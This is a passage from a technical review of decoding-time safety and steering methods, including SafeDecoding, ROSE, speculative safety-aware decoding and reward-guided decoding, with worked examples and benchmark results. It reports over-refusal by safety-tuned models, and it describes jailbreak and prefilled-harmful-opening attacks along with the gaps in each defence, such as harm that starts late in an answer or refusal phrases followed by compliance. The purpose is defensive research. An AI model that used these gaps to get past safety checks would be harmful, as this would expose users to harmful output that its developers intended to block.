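### A safety-tuned copy of the base model

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) adjust only the first two tokens of the reply. They noticed that when a chat model complies with a harmful request, words that begin a refusal are usually still among its most likely first tokens. A modest increase in their probabilities can then be enough to make the model start its reply with one of them.

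The safety signal comes from an expert, a copy of the base model with extra safety training. To create the training data, the researchers wrote 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, had the base model answer each one twice, and used GPT-4 to keep only the clear refusals. Training on these refusals (at most 72) takes less than a minute. The researchers used the base model's own refusals because training on other people's wording could change the expert's most likely tokens so much that combining the two models would produce ungrammatical text.

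At each of the first two steps, SafeDecoding builds a shared candidate set. It takes the k most likely tokens from each model and increases k until the two lists have at least five tokens in common. The plausibility mask from contrastive decoding can leave a single harmful candidate when the base model is very confident, but this rule always leaves at least five. Each candidate then gets the score

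p(token) + α [p′(token) − p(token)]

where p is the base model's probability and p′ is the expert's. With α = 0 this is the base model and with α = 1 it is the expert. Xu and colleagues use α = 3, which goes well beyond the expert.

Suppose a harmful request leads to these invented probabilities for the first token of the answer.

| | Sure | I | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
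| Expert | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Score with α = 3 | −1.45 | 1.95 | 0.50 |

"I" has the highest score, and is likely to lead to "I cannot". A negative score can't be a probability, but this doesn't affect the paper's main experiments, which take the highest-scoring token. To sample instead, an operator first has to convert the scores to probabilities, for example with a softmax. Sampling also weakens the protection slightly. When Xu and colleagues tried top-p sampling on Vicuna, harmful requests succeeded more often as p increased.

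The rule works on probabilities instead of logits, so it is not reweighting in the sense of the earlier formula. One benefit is that tokens with low probability under both models stay unlikely. If the base model gives a token 0.001 and the expert gives it 0.01, the score is only 0.028, even though the expert's probability is ten times as high. For a harmless request, the two models should give mostly similar probabilities, so the second term is close to zero and the answer hardly changes.

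Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models of about 7 billion parameters, using six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around safety training. On Vicuna, a chatbot with weak safety training, it cut the jailbreaks' success rates from 40–100 per cent to 0–9 per cent. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already fairly robust, the highest rate fell from 32 to 4 per cent. The models lost little usefulness on MT-Bench, which scores answers to general requests out of 10. Vicuna fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2 from 6.38 to 6.07. Generation took 7 per cent longer on Vicuna and 3 per cent longer on Llama 2.

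The expert would be a poor replacement for the base model. Used alone in place of Vicuna, it scored only 3.46 on MT-Bench because it refused many harmless requests. It was also slightly less safe than the combination in three of the four jailbreak tests run on both. Mixing the two models for two tokens keeps most of the expert's caution and most of the base model's usefulness.

The jailbreak results have a weakness, because the program that measures success rates counts any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as safe. In 31 of 250 answers, the model first refused and then complied, as one would expect from a method that controls only the opening. These cases make up about one in eight answers, although Xu and colleagues call them rare. The team also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, which is a better check. Vicuna's averages fell from between 3.6 and 4.9 to between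 1.1 and 1.4, so its improvement is real. In one test of the Guanaco model, only 2 per cent of jailbreaks counted as successful, but the average harm rating was still 2.54.

SafeDecoding also needs a base model that already has some tendency to refuse. Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without safety restrictions, produced almost no refusals for the training set until the researchers instructed it to reject everything. SafeDecoding lowered the jailbreak success rate in five of the six tests, but the rate stayed at 100 per cent in the sixth.

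### A small model with deeper safety training

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) try to extend the protection beyond the opening without retraining a large model. They apply Qi and colleagues' deeper training to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which then guides models with 7 and 13 billion.

Replacing SafeDecoding's expert with the small model and leaving it on for the whole answer didn't work. Any α high enough to make Llama-2-13B safe also made it much worse at school mathematics. The solution was to switch automatically between two settings.

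The switch relies on speculative sampling, a technique for speeding up large models. The small model drafts a few tokens, here three, and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. Drafted tokens are kept if they match the combined output of the two models. The match ratio is the fraction that match in each block of seven tokens. It is high on harmless requests, where the models mostly agree, and low on harmful ones, where the small model drafts a refusal while the large one favors an answer.

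Each answer starts with the setting for harmless requests. As in SafeDecoding, the candidates are tokens that appear near the top of both models' lists, but if none of the large model's top few choices is among them, the method uses the large model's own list. The small model's weight, α, is low (0.3 for the Llama 2 models). When the match ratio falls below a threshold, the method switches to the union of the two models' ten most likely tokens and raises α to 0.8. The union can keep refusals among the candidates even if the large model has already begun a harmful answer and ranks them too low for the shared list. The paper's description gives the switching rule correctly, but its pseudo-code reverses it.

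The researchers compared this method with SafeDecoding and with applying the deeper training directly to the large model. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat as percentages. The first two columns show how often the model's answer was harmful when it already began with 10 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The last two columns show how often the model refused questions from XSTest, which are harmless but sound dangerous. A language model identified the refusals for the first of these columns, and a search for refusal phrases identified them for the second.

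| | Harmful after 10 tokens | Harmful after 40 tokens | GSM8K score | False refusals, judged | False refusals, by phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 33.0 | 34.6 | 15.9 | 20.0 | 26.8 |
| Deeper training of the large model | 1.2 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 29.6 | 49.2 |
| SafeDecoding | 33.9 | 33.3 | 14.6 | 28.4 | 65.6 |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 3.6 | 9.7 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 30.4 |

SafeDecoding gives no protection once a harmful answer has begun. It also has the largest gap between the two measures of false refusal. The gap probably arises because SafeDecoding often makes the model open with a refusal phrase, after which the base model answers the harmless question anyway. If so, this is the same behaviour as in the 31 answers that refused and then complied.

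Guidance from the small model is nearly as effective as retraining the large one and causes far fewer false refusals. On Vicuna it was more effective, with 10.9 per cent harmful answers after 10 tokens, compared with 20.6 per cent for retraining. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, guided by a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate of harmful answers fell from 46.7 to 2.5 per cent. The guidance lowered the GSM8K score from 81.8 to 75.2 per cent, while retraining lowered it to 10.3. Generation also became faster, taking 11 per cent less time per token on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 29 per cent less on the 13-billion-parameter version.

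SafeDecoding still protected Vicuna better against jailbreaks. In the three jailbreak tests that Wang, Zhu and Cheng ran, 0 to 4 per cent of attacks succeeded with SafeDecoding, compared with 8 to 18 per cent with their own method. They suspect their method did worse because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style. An operator worried mainly about the first words of an answer might therefore prefer SafeDecoding for a model like Vicuna.

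The switch also becomes less sensitive as an answer goes on. The threshold starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.1 after every block in which the setting doesn't change. After six such blocks, or 42 tokens, it reaches zero, and then only a block without a single match could trigger the safer setting. The researchers lower the threshold because the two models agree more as the text gets longer, and because they want to preserve usefulness. But an answer that starts harmlessly and turns harmful in its second paragraph would get only the weaker setting. Their tests place the harmful text before the model's first token, so they don't cover this case.

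CARE, another method, also decides during generation when to step in.

### One model with two prompts

The third way compares a single model's outputs under two prompts. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) introduces reverse prompt contrastive decoding, which runs a chat model once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that encourages unsafe behaviour. It then lowers the probability of tokens that the second prompt makes more likely. Wang and colleagues' survey of decoding methods places ROSE in the same family as DExperts. In the survey's general formula, softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), z⁺ for ROSE is the logits under the ordinary prompt and z⁻ is the logits under the reverse prompt.

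In the neighbour example, the instruction to be polite gave "stupid", "friendly" and "tall" probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose an instruction to be rude gives them 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. With α = 1, the adjusted probabilities are 0.03, 0.73 and 0.23. Comparing the polite prompt with no prompt, as classifier-free guidance does, left "stupid" at 0.08 at the corresponding strength. A reverse prompt can produce a stronger signal because it makes the unwanted tokens stand out more.

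ROSE improved the safety of models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on several benchmarks without training. Its main drawback is that the model must process every request twice. Adversarial contrastive decoding, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also uses opposite prompts but optimises them instead of relying on handwritten ones. This requires some preparation for each model but doesn't change its weights. Self-CD also uses two prompts, but to reduce refusals.

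The contrast between the two prompts is useful only if the reverse prompt changes the model's probabilities. If safety training makes the model refuse under both prompts, the two sets of logits are nearly the same and the contrast adds little, but there is also little to correct. The problem is more serious when a harmful request is so persuasive that the model complies under both prompts, because the contrast is again close to zero but the answer is harmful.

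SafeInfer first changes the model's internal activations to favour safe answers, then adjusts the token probabilities with the help of a fine-tuned model, much as SafeDecoding does. Banerjee (2025), its lead author, describes it in the doctoral thesis *Tutoring Large Language Models to Be Domain-Adaptive, Precise and Safe*. The tests include HarmEval, a set of about 550 questions in 11 categories that usage policies typically forbid. When Banerjee varied the setting γ, both harmful answers and over-refusals were least common near γ = 0.5, so an operator tuning it wouldn't have to trade one against the other, at least near that value. Because SafeInfer combines two interventions, it's unclear from the overall result how much the change to the token probabilities contributed.

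### Cost, training and differences in ability

| Source of the signal | Training | Running cost | If expert and base model differ in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of wanted and unwanted text | One or two small models, on labelled text | Two runs of a small model per token | Shared weaknesses largely cancel |
| Safety-tuned copy | Up to 72 refusals, under a minute | A second run of a full-size model, for two tokens | Small gap at first, but the copy refuses too much |
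| Small safe model | A small model, on refusals that come late in an answer | Less time than the base model alone | The small model's mistakes can enter the answer |
| One model with two prompts | None for ROSE | A second run of the full-size model per token | No gap |

All the methods that use a second model add or compare scores token by token, so the second model must share the base model's vocabulary. This limits the choice of small models. Wang, Zhu and Cheng, for example, had to find a small model with a matching vocabulary for each large model.

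The last column of the table explains most of the differences in usefulness. Suppose the next token is a digit in a calculation. The large model gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 and a particular wrong one 0.05, while the small safe model gives them 0.3 and 0.6. This disagreement has nothing to do with safety, but the mixing rule still shifts probability towards the small model's choice. With α = 0.8, the right digit scores 0.42 and the wrong one 0.49, so the wrong digit ranks higher. With α = 0.3, the scores are 0.72 and 0.22, so the right digit stays ahead. This is why Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding uses the higher value only when a request appears harmful. Even so, Llama-2-13B's score on GSM8K fell from 32.3 to 26.5 per cent with this method, while SafeDecoding, whose expert is as large as the base model, left it at 31.5.

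DExperts avoids most of this problem by subtracting one small model from another. If the expert and the anti-expert are equally bad at arithmetic and both give the correct digit a probability of 0.3, the difference is zero and the base model's choice doesn't change. This fits the results with GPT-2, where small experts reduced toxicity as well as large ones did and made the text only somewhat less fluent. The same idea could help with a small safe model. Subtracting the logits of the version from before safety training would leave mainly the effect of that training, but would require running one more small model at every token.

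A safety-tuned copy has nearly the same knowledge as its base model, and two prompts use exactly the same model, so neither comparison has a gap in arithmetic ability. For the largest systems, though, both take a lot of compute if they run for the whole answer, as they must to catch harmful text that starts late. A small model takes little enough compute to run throughout, but the stronger the base model, the more their disagreement will reflect ability instead of safety. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested nothing larger than 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well a small model could guide one of today's strongest systems.

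## Judging a token by how the whole answer will turn out

Comparing two models shows which next tokens look safer, but developers usually care about the finished answer. A harmless-looking token can lead to a harmful ending. Even a perfect rule about which tokens are acceptable can produce finished answers in the wrong proportions when a sampler applies it one token at a time.

### Why rescaling at every step distorts the result

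*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that writes three binary digits. Each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so all eight strings are equally likely. A developer wants only strings with exactly one 1, which are 001, 010 and 100. Each of these should have a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the sampler uses a hard mask that blocks any digit after which no valid string is possible. The first digit can be 0 or 1, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 1, the other two digits must be 0, so 100 comes up half the time. After a 0, the single 1 can come second or third, so 001 and 010 each come up a quarter of the time. Two of the four strings that begin with 0 are valid, but only one of the four that begin with 1 is. The mask doesn't adjust the first digit's probabilities for this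 difference.

The error can be much larger in a safety setting. Suppose a model begins half of its answers to a harmful request with "Sure" and half with "Sorry", and that 1 per cent of the "Sure" answers and all of the "Sorry" answers are safe. A mask that blocks a token only when no safe ending remains would leave "Sure" at 50 per cent, even though only about 1 per cent of the model's safe answers begin with it.

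Top-k and top-p truncation distort whole texts in the same way, because they also rescale the remaining probabilities at every step. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares this with removing the same tokens but rescaling only once, over all complete texts. The two methods can rank a pair of texts in opposite orders. For some models, the KL divergence between the two distributions grows in proportion to the maximum text length.

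But removing the distortion didn't improve the writing. Gareev and colleagues approximated the once-rescaled distribution by drawing many complete texts and accepting or rejecting each in turn. They used Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. In most settings the texts resembled human writing less than texts from ordinary truncation did. They were also shorter and more repetitive. A model's own probabilities are a poor measure of quality, so reproducing them more faithfully needn't improve the text.

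### The exact weight for each token

Let r(y) be the score of a complete answer y, for example from a reward model, which is a model trained to score text by how good or safe people judge it to be. The trade-off between signal and closeness applies to whole answers just as it does to tokens, and its solution has the same form:

q(y) = p(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z

Many papers write 1/β where this formula has λ. To draw from q one token at a time, the sampler needs the probability of each candidate v after the text so far, c. That is the total probability under q of all answers that begin with c and then v, divided by the total for all answers that begin with c. The base model gives each answer that starts with c and v a probability of p(c) × p(v|c) × p(rest|c, v). Since p(c) and Z are the same for every candidate, they cancel, which leaves

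q(v|c) ∝ p(v|c) × Σ p(rest|c, v) exp(λr)

where the sum runs over every way of finishing the answer. The sum is the average of exp(λr) over the base model's continuations, so the exact method multiplies each token's probability by that average.

For the binary strings, a valid string has a weight of 1 and any other string a weight of 0. The average weight is 1/2 after a first digit of 0 and 1/4 after a 1. Multiplying these averages by the base probabilities and rescaling gives a first digit of 0 a probability of 2/3 and a 1 a probability of 1/3. The two valid strings that begin with 0 split the 2/3 equally, so all three valid strings have a probability of 1/3.

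A yes-or-no safety label works the same way. If safe answers have a weight of 1 and unsafe ones 0, the average is the chance that the answer will end safely. Multiplying each token's probability by this chance is the rule that Yang and Klein use in FUDGE. It gives exactly the right distribution if the chances are right, because at each step the rescaled factor is

P(safe | text so far and token) / P(safe | text so far)

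Multiplying these factors over the whole answer cancels each numerator with the next denominator. A safe answer's probability becomes its base probability divided by the overall chance of a safe answer, and an unsafe answer's probability becomes zero.

A softer penalty can give an unsafe answer a weight of exp(−λ) instead of 0. If an answer has a chance P of ending safely after a given token, that token's factor is then P + (1 − P)exp(−λ). In the neighbour example, "stupid" had a 0.1 chance of leading to polite text, so its factor is 0.1 under the strict rule and 0.22 at λ = 2.

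Calculating the average exactly is infeasible for ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible continuations. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the number grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Practical methods therefore estimate the average or replace it with something easier to learn.

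### Averaging before or after exponentiating

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a value function V, which gives the expected final score of a partial answer if the base model writes the rest. The method, controlled decoding, multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the value after adding that token. For each token separately, this best balances raising the value against staying close to the base model's probabilities. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that setting a goal for each token is more restrictive than setting one for the whole answer.

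The exact rule averages exp(λr), whereas controlled decoding averages r first and then exponentiates. The results differ when a token can lead to very different endings. Suppose a user asks about the dose of a medicine, and the base model is equally likely to begin with "Ask" or "Take". "Ask" always leads to advice to ask a pharmacist, which scores 1. "Take" leads to the right dose half the time, which scores 3, and to a wrong dose the other half, which scores −1. Both openings have an average score of 1, so controlled decoding leaves them equally likely. With λ = 1, the exact rule gives "Ask" a factor of 2.7 and "Take" a factor of 10.2. Both methods adjust the later token that sets the dose as well, with these results:

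| Finished answer | Base model | Controlled decoding | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a pharmacist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Right dose | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Wrong dose | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The exact rule favours the riskier opening because the sampler can still steer away from the wrong dose later. If the adjustment stopped after the first token, the exact rule would produce a wrong dose about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for controlled decoding. A method that adjusts only the opening, such as SafeDecoding, would therefore be safer with values that assume no further steering.

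Exponentiating the average also weakens the effect of a yes-or-no label. If safe answers score 1 and unsafe ones 0, no token's factor can be more than exp(λ) times another's. In the neighbour example at λ = 1, controlled decoding gives "stupid", "friendly" and "tall" probabilities of 0.48, 0.39 and 0.13, whereas multiplying by the chances of a safe answer gave 0.19, 0.61 and 0.20. Even a token that always leads to an unsafe answer could still be chosen. For their tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues use the logarithm of a classifier's probability as the score. This has no lower limit, so it allows much stronger penalties.

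### Learning to predict the ending

To train FUDGE's classifier, Yang and Klein cut each complete text at every possible point and labeled each beginning by how the complete text turned out. The classifier therefore learns to predict how an unfinished text will turn out. For the couplets, they used 10 million texts generated by GPT-2.

In one of the couplets, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" and have exactly ten syllables. After seven syllables the sampler could have picked "clear", which rhymes, but the line would have been too short. It picked "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. A mask that checked only for broken rules would not have favored "pretty" at that point. FUDGE can't guarantee success, though, because its classifier makes mistakes and the shortlist of likely tokens may leave out the right one.

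Mudgal and colleagues train one version of their value function on the same kind of data. The base model writes complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict the final score from each partial answer. Training minimises the squared error, which is lowest when the function predicts the average final score, the value they want.

Another version, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of a partial answer equals the average value after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It trains the value function to match the weighted average of its own predictions one token later, and the reward model scores only complete answers. CD-Q can learn from stored answers that the base model didn't write, but training still requires the base model's token probabilities.

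A value function can also choose between longer pieces of text. In blockwise decoding, the base model drafts several blocks of tokens, and the sampler keeps the one with the highest value. This method is usually compared with best-of-K, which writes K complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise decoding matched best-of-K's scores with up to 10 times fewer candidates. It also lets users start reading before the answer is finished. Value-filtered decoding uses similar predictions to decide which tokens to remove.

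A value function trained on the base model's answers can be unreliable once steering begins. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* that steering leads to text the base model seldom writes, so the value function has seen few examples of it. They first train the value function on four base-model answers per prompt, then use it to guide the writing of new answers and train it again on those. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the guided answers to the base model's in 77.5 per cent of comparisons on a dialogue task.

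After this retraining, the value function estimates the final score when the guided sampler, rather than the base model, writes the rest of the answer. In the medicine example, a sampler following the exact rule would finish a "Take" answer with an average score of 2.93, compared with 1 for the base model. The exact value of "Take" is 2.33, the logarithm of its factor. This is lower than 2.93 because it subtracts the KL divergence needed to steer the rest of the answer.

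### Using reward models on unfinished answers

Many developers already have reward models that score complete answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns a score r for each answer such that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). This formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies such a reward model directly to unfinished answers. At each step, it appends each of the 10 most likely tokens to the text, scores the 10 results, and adds w times the score to the base model's output for that token. The paper's formula doesn't specify whether this output is a probability or its logarithm. Einbinder and colleagues describe ARGS with probabilities, while Rashid and colleagues use log-probabilities. Log-probabilities fit the paper's sampling formula better, because it exponentiates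 the sum. With w = 0, the formula then returns the base model's probabilities unchanged, whereas using probabilities would flatten 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.45, 0.29 and 0.25. If ARGS uses log-probabilities, it is ordinary reweighting, and the earlier example in which a very unlikely token could win doesn't apply to it.

In tests on LLaMA-7B, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6 per cent over greedy decoding. This is weak evidence of better answers, because the same reward model guided the text and scored it. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the ARGS answers better or equal in 64.3 per cent of cases. As the weight w increased, the average reward rose and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect it fell because a high weight favours short-term gains.

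In 2024, Rashid and colleagues proved that training a reward model on complete answers doesn't constrain its scores for partial ones. The model could score every unfinished answer as 0 and assign the real score only at the last token, which would fit the training data perfectly but give the sampler no guidance until the end. The proof shows only that this can happen, and real reward models usually do better. ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57 when Rashid and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using a GPT-2 model.

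PARGS instead trains the reward model on partial answers. It cuts both answers in each comparison to the same length and treats the beginning of the preferred answer as preferable too. With enough data, the difference between the scores of two beginnings then reflects how often an answer with one beats an answer with the other. PARGS raised the average reward for the summaries to 2.36, close to the 2.41 of a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning.

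PARGS still doesn't sample from the distribution that fine-tuning on complete answers aims at. Rashid and colleagues proved that its probability for the next token is proportional to a ratio of two fine-tuned distributions, one over beginnings of length i and another over beginnings of length i − 1:

π(next token | text so far) ∝ πᵢ(text so far and next token) / πᵢ₋₁(text so far)

In a single distribution over whole answers, the probability of a beginning must equal the total probability of all its one-token extensions. PARGS uses a separate distribution for each length, and nothing in the training makes them satisfy this rule. Rashid and colleagues therefore conclude that PARGS can't match the distribution of any single fine-tuned model. They accept this in exchange for a running time that doesn't grow exponentially with length.

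The practical harm from this mismatch is hard to measure. On a dialogue task with Llama-2-7B, PARGS scored −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, but the standard errors were nearly 0.2, so the difference could be due to chance. Best-of-10 scored 0.17, much better than either, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of PARGS. Best-of-10 added 9 times the base model's computation, while PARGS, which used a much smaller reward model, added about half the base model's computation.

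### When the best answer has a poor beginning

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, a later paper by Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), proved that both PARGS and controlled decoding can give a low score to the beginning of the best possible answer. In its example for controlled decoding, the base model is equally likely to write an answer that scores 6 or one that scores −6 after beginning A, and always writes an answer that scores 4 after beginning B. Controlled decoding scores each beginning by its average, which is 0 for A and 4 for B, so it gives B the higher score even though the best answer starts with A.

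The example for PARGS is a training set with three comparisons. The best answer wins one, but two bad answers that share its beginning lose the other two. PARGS therefore learns a win rate of only one third for that beginning.

Their solution, FaRMA, trains the score of a partial answer to equal the highest score after one more token. Applied at every step, this makes it the score of the best possible ending. Rashid and colleagues argue that a value shouldn't depend on the base model, since the base model is what they want to improve. But the exact rule does depend on it, through the average over the base model's continuations. To compare that average with ordinary scores, take its logarithm and divide by λ:

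| How the beginning is scored | Beginning A | Beginning B |
|---|---|---|
| Average ending (controlled decoding) | 0 | 4 |
| Exact rule, λ = 0.1 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Exact rule, λ = 1 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Best ending (FaRMA) | 6 | 4 |

The exact score approaches the average when λ is small and the value of the best ending when λ is large. In this example, A scores higher than B once λ exceeds about 0.34, so controlled decoding is wrong to rank B higher only if the developer wants fairly strong steering.

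Scoring by the best ending poses a safety risk. Almost any harmful beginning could still turn into a refusal, so its best ending may score nearly as high as a harmless beginning's. But a base model might hardly ever write that refusal, as the tests with harmful openings showed. FaRMA's tests measured general helpfulness and harmlessness and did not include such openings.

FaRMA's clearest advantage is speed. As tested, ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding call the reward model once for each of 10 candidates, while FaRMA scores the whole vocabulary in one call. The table shows results for 100 summaries written with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes the model on people's preferences.

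| Method | Average reward | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 |

The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.19, so FaRMA's lead over the other guided methods is probably real. On a dialogue task, its lead over PARGS was within the margin of error.

### A reward for every token

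*GenARM*, by Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), gives the reward model the form of a language model. The score of a complete answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under this model:

r(y) = Σ log π_r(token | text before it)

Training still uses people's preferences between complete answers. Because an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, training also determines each token's score. In one example, a model trained on harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel". To generate text, GenARM multiplies the base model's probability for each token by π_r raised to the power λ, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. In Hinton's terms, this is a product of two experts.

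Xu and colleagues proved that this form of reward model doesn't restrict the preferences it can represent. Subtracting a constant for each prompt turns any reward function into a log-probability without changing the preferences or the ideal distribution. But the proof concerns complete answers, while GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token.

In the binary-string example, suppose the base model is uniform and π_r gives each of the three valid strings a probability of 1/3. The three should then stay equally likely at any strength λ. Under π_r, the first digit is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3. At λ = 2, GenARM squares these to 1/9 and 4/9 and rescales them to 1/5 and 4/5. The string 100 therefore has a probability of 0.2, while 001 and 010 have 0.4 each. At λ = 1 the result is correct here, but only because the base model is uniform.

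Despite this, GenARM performed well. On 300 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers to those of ARGS in 65 per cent of cases and preferred those of ARGS in 26 per cent. Against a model fine-tuned with DPO, GenARM won 48 per cent of comparisons and lost 45 per cent. It took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens, slightly less than ARGS. Transfer-Q, which looks ahead by writing 20 more tokens after each candidate, took 131 seconds.

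GenARM also tested whether a small model can guide a much larger one. A 7-billion-parameter reward model guided Tulu 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. On a test of general instructions, this closed more than 70 per cent of the gap between the unguided model and a DPO version of the same size when each model's answers were compared with those of the smallest Tulu 2 model, and between 50 and about 60 per cent when they were compared with GPT-4's. The test measured overall answer quality, so it doesn't show how well such guidance would prevent harmful answers.

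On the same test, ARGS produced gibberish at its usual weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4. They suspect that scores for partial answers become less accurate as the text gets longer. GenARM can also combine several reward models, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

### Correcting the mix with several drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo, an established statistical method, starts with an imperfect rule for choosing tokens and corrects the results by comparing several drafts. Dang and colleagues credit Loula and colleagues (2025) with using it to correct the bias of hard masks on language models. The sampler keeps k unfinished answers, known as particles, and repeats three steps for each new token:

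1. Propose: add a token to each draft, chosen by a simple rule such as the base model with a hard mask.
2. Weight: compare how probable the token is under the intended distribution with how probable the rule made it.
3. Resample: draw k drafts from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so that some appear more than once and others disappear.

With a hard mask, the weight is the base model's total probability for the allowed tokens. Suppose a sampler uses 600 drafts to generate the binary strings. After the first digit, about 300 begin with 0 and 300 with 1. Drafts that begin with 0 can continue with either digit, so their weight is 1. Drafts that begin with 1 must continue with 0, which has a base probability of 1/2, so their weight is 1/2. Resampling leaves about 400 drafts that begin with 0 and 200 that begin with 1. At the third digit, every draft has one valid choice and a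 weight of 1/2, so the proportions stay the same and each valid string ends up with about 200 drafts.

The correction is exact only as the number of drafts approaches infinity. With a single draft there is nothing to compare, so the result is the same as using the mask alone. With a few drafts, the result depends heavily on chance, and the surviving drafts may all be copies of one beginning. The sampler must also run the base model for every draft, so 16 drafts require roughly 16 times the computation of one.

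For a safety score, each draft's weight can include a value function's estimate of the score the finished answer will get. Each step multiplies the weight by the new estimate divided by the old one. The intermediate estimates cancel over the whole answer, and the actual score replaces the estimate at the last token. A poor value function therefore requires more drafts but doesn't change the distribution that the method approaches. Mistakes in the final score still affect that distribution.

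### Better rules for proposing tokens

A better rule for proposing tokens reduces the number of drafts the sampler needs. Dang and colleagues improve on the ordinary mask in two ways for structured output such as JSON, a data format that programs read. An ordinary mask blocks a token only if no valid ending of any length is possible, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches the length limit and produces invalid output.

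Their first method, globally constrained decoding (GCD), blocks any token after which the output can't be validly completed within the token limit, so every output is valid. It represents the rules as a finite automaton, a set of states with the tokens that lead from one to another. Before generation begins, it works backwards from the valid end states to find which states can still reach one with each number of tokens remaining.

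The second method, P-GCD, also estimates how likely a valid ending is. It trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of language model, to imitate the base model. Since the simpler model's predictions depend only on a limited number of hidden states, P-GCD can add up the probabilities of all valid continuations without listing them. This sum approximates the average that the exact rule needs. The sampler then combines the simpler model's predictions with the base model's.

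The table shows the percentage of correct results when Llama-3.1-8B translated questions into database queries.

| Number of drafts | Ordinary mask | GCD | P-GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from using more drafts. P-GCD performs worst with one draft, when no resampling can correct its errors, and best with four, though its lead over GCD is small.

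In a test of writing function calls in JSON, P-GCD with four drafts got 70.5 per cent right, compared with 69.7 per cent for the ordinary mask with 16. The mask with 16 drafts produced valid JSON 95.4 per cent of the time, while GCD and P-GCD always did. But this P-GCD result used the largest hidden Markov model, which made each token take 10.2 times as long as unconstrained writing, compared with 1.08 times for the ordinary mask and 1.10 for GCD. If time grew in proportion to the number of drafts, P-GCD with four would take more than twice as long as the mask with 16. With the smallest hidden Markov model, P-GCD took 3.1 times as long as unconstrained writing and got 71.5 per cent right with 16 drafts. GCD is easier to justify than P-GCD because it adds almost no time.

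An automaton can enforce a format or exclude a list of phrases, but it can't detect harmful advice in unfamiliar words. For that, the sampler needs a learned estimate of how the answer will end. Rashid and colleagues describe one such method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which trains a function for each position in the answer to approximate the exact average and uses these functions to guide the drafts.

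## Building a factuality signal from documents, stored text or the model itself

The value functions described so far learn from finished answers that a reward model has scored. Such scores are hard to get for factual accuracy, because checking an answer usually means looking it up. Researchers have instead built factuality signals from a document supplied with the question, from a large store of text, or from the model's own intermediate calculations.

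### Running the model with and without a document

Language models don't always use the text they are given. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which Meta's LLaMA was given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date.

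Their remedy, context-aware decoding (CAD), runs the model twice at every token, once with the document and once without it:

q(token) ∝ p(token | document, question) × [p(token | document, question) / p(token | question)]^α

The base model is the model with the document in its prompt. The signal is the logarithm of the ratio, and α is the strength. This is classifier-free guidance with γ = 1 + α and a document in place of the instruction. The example below uses invented probabilities for the World Cup question.

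| | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
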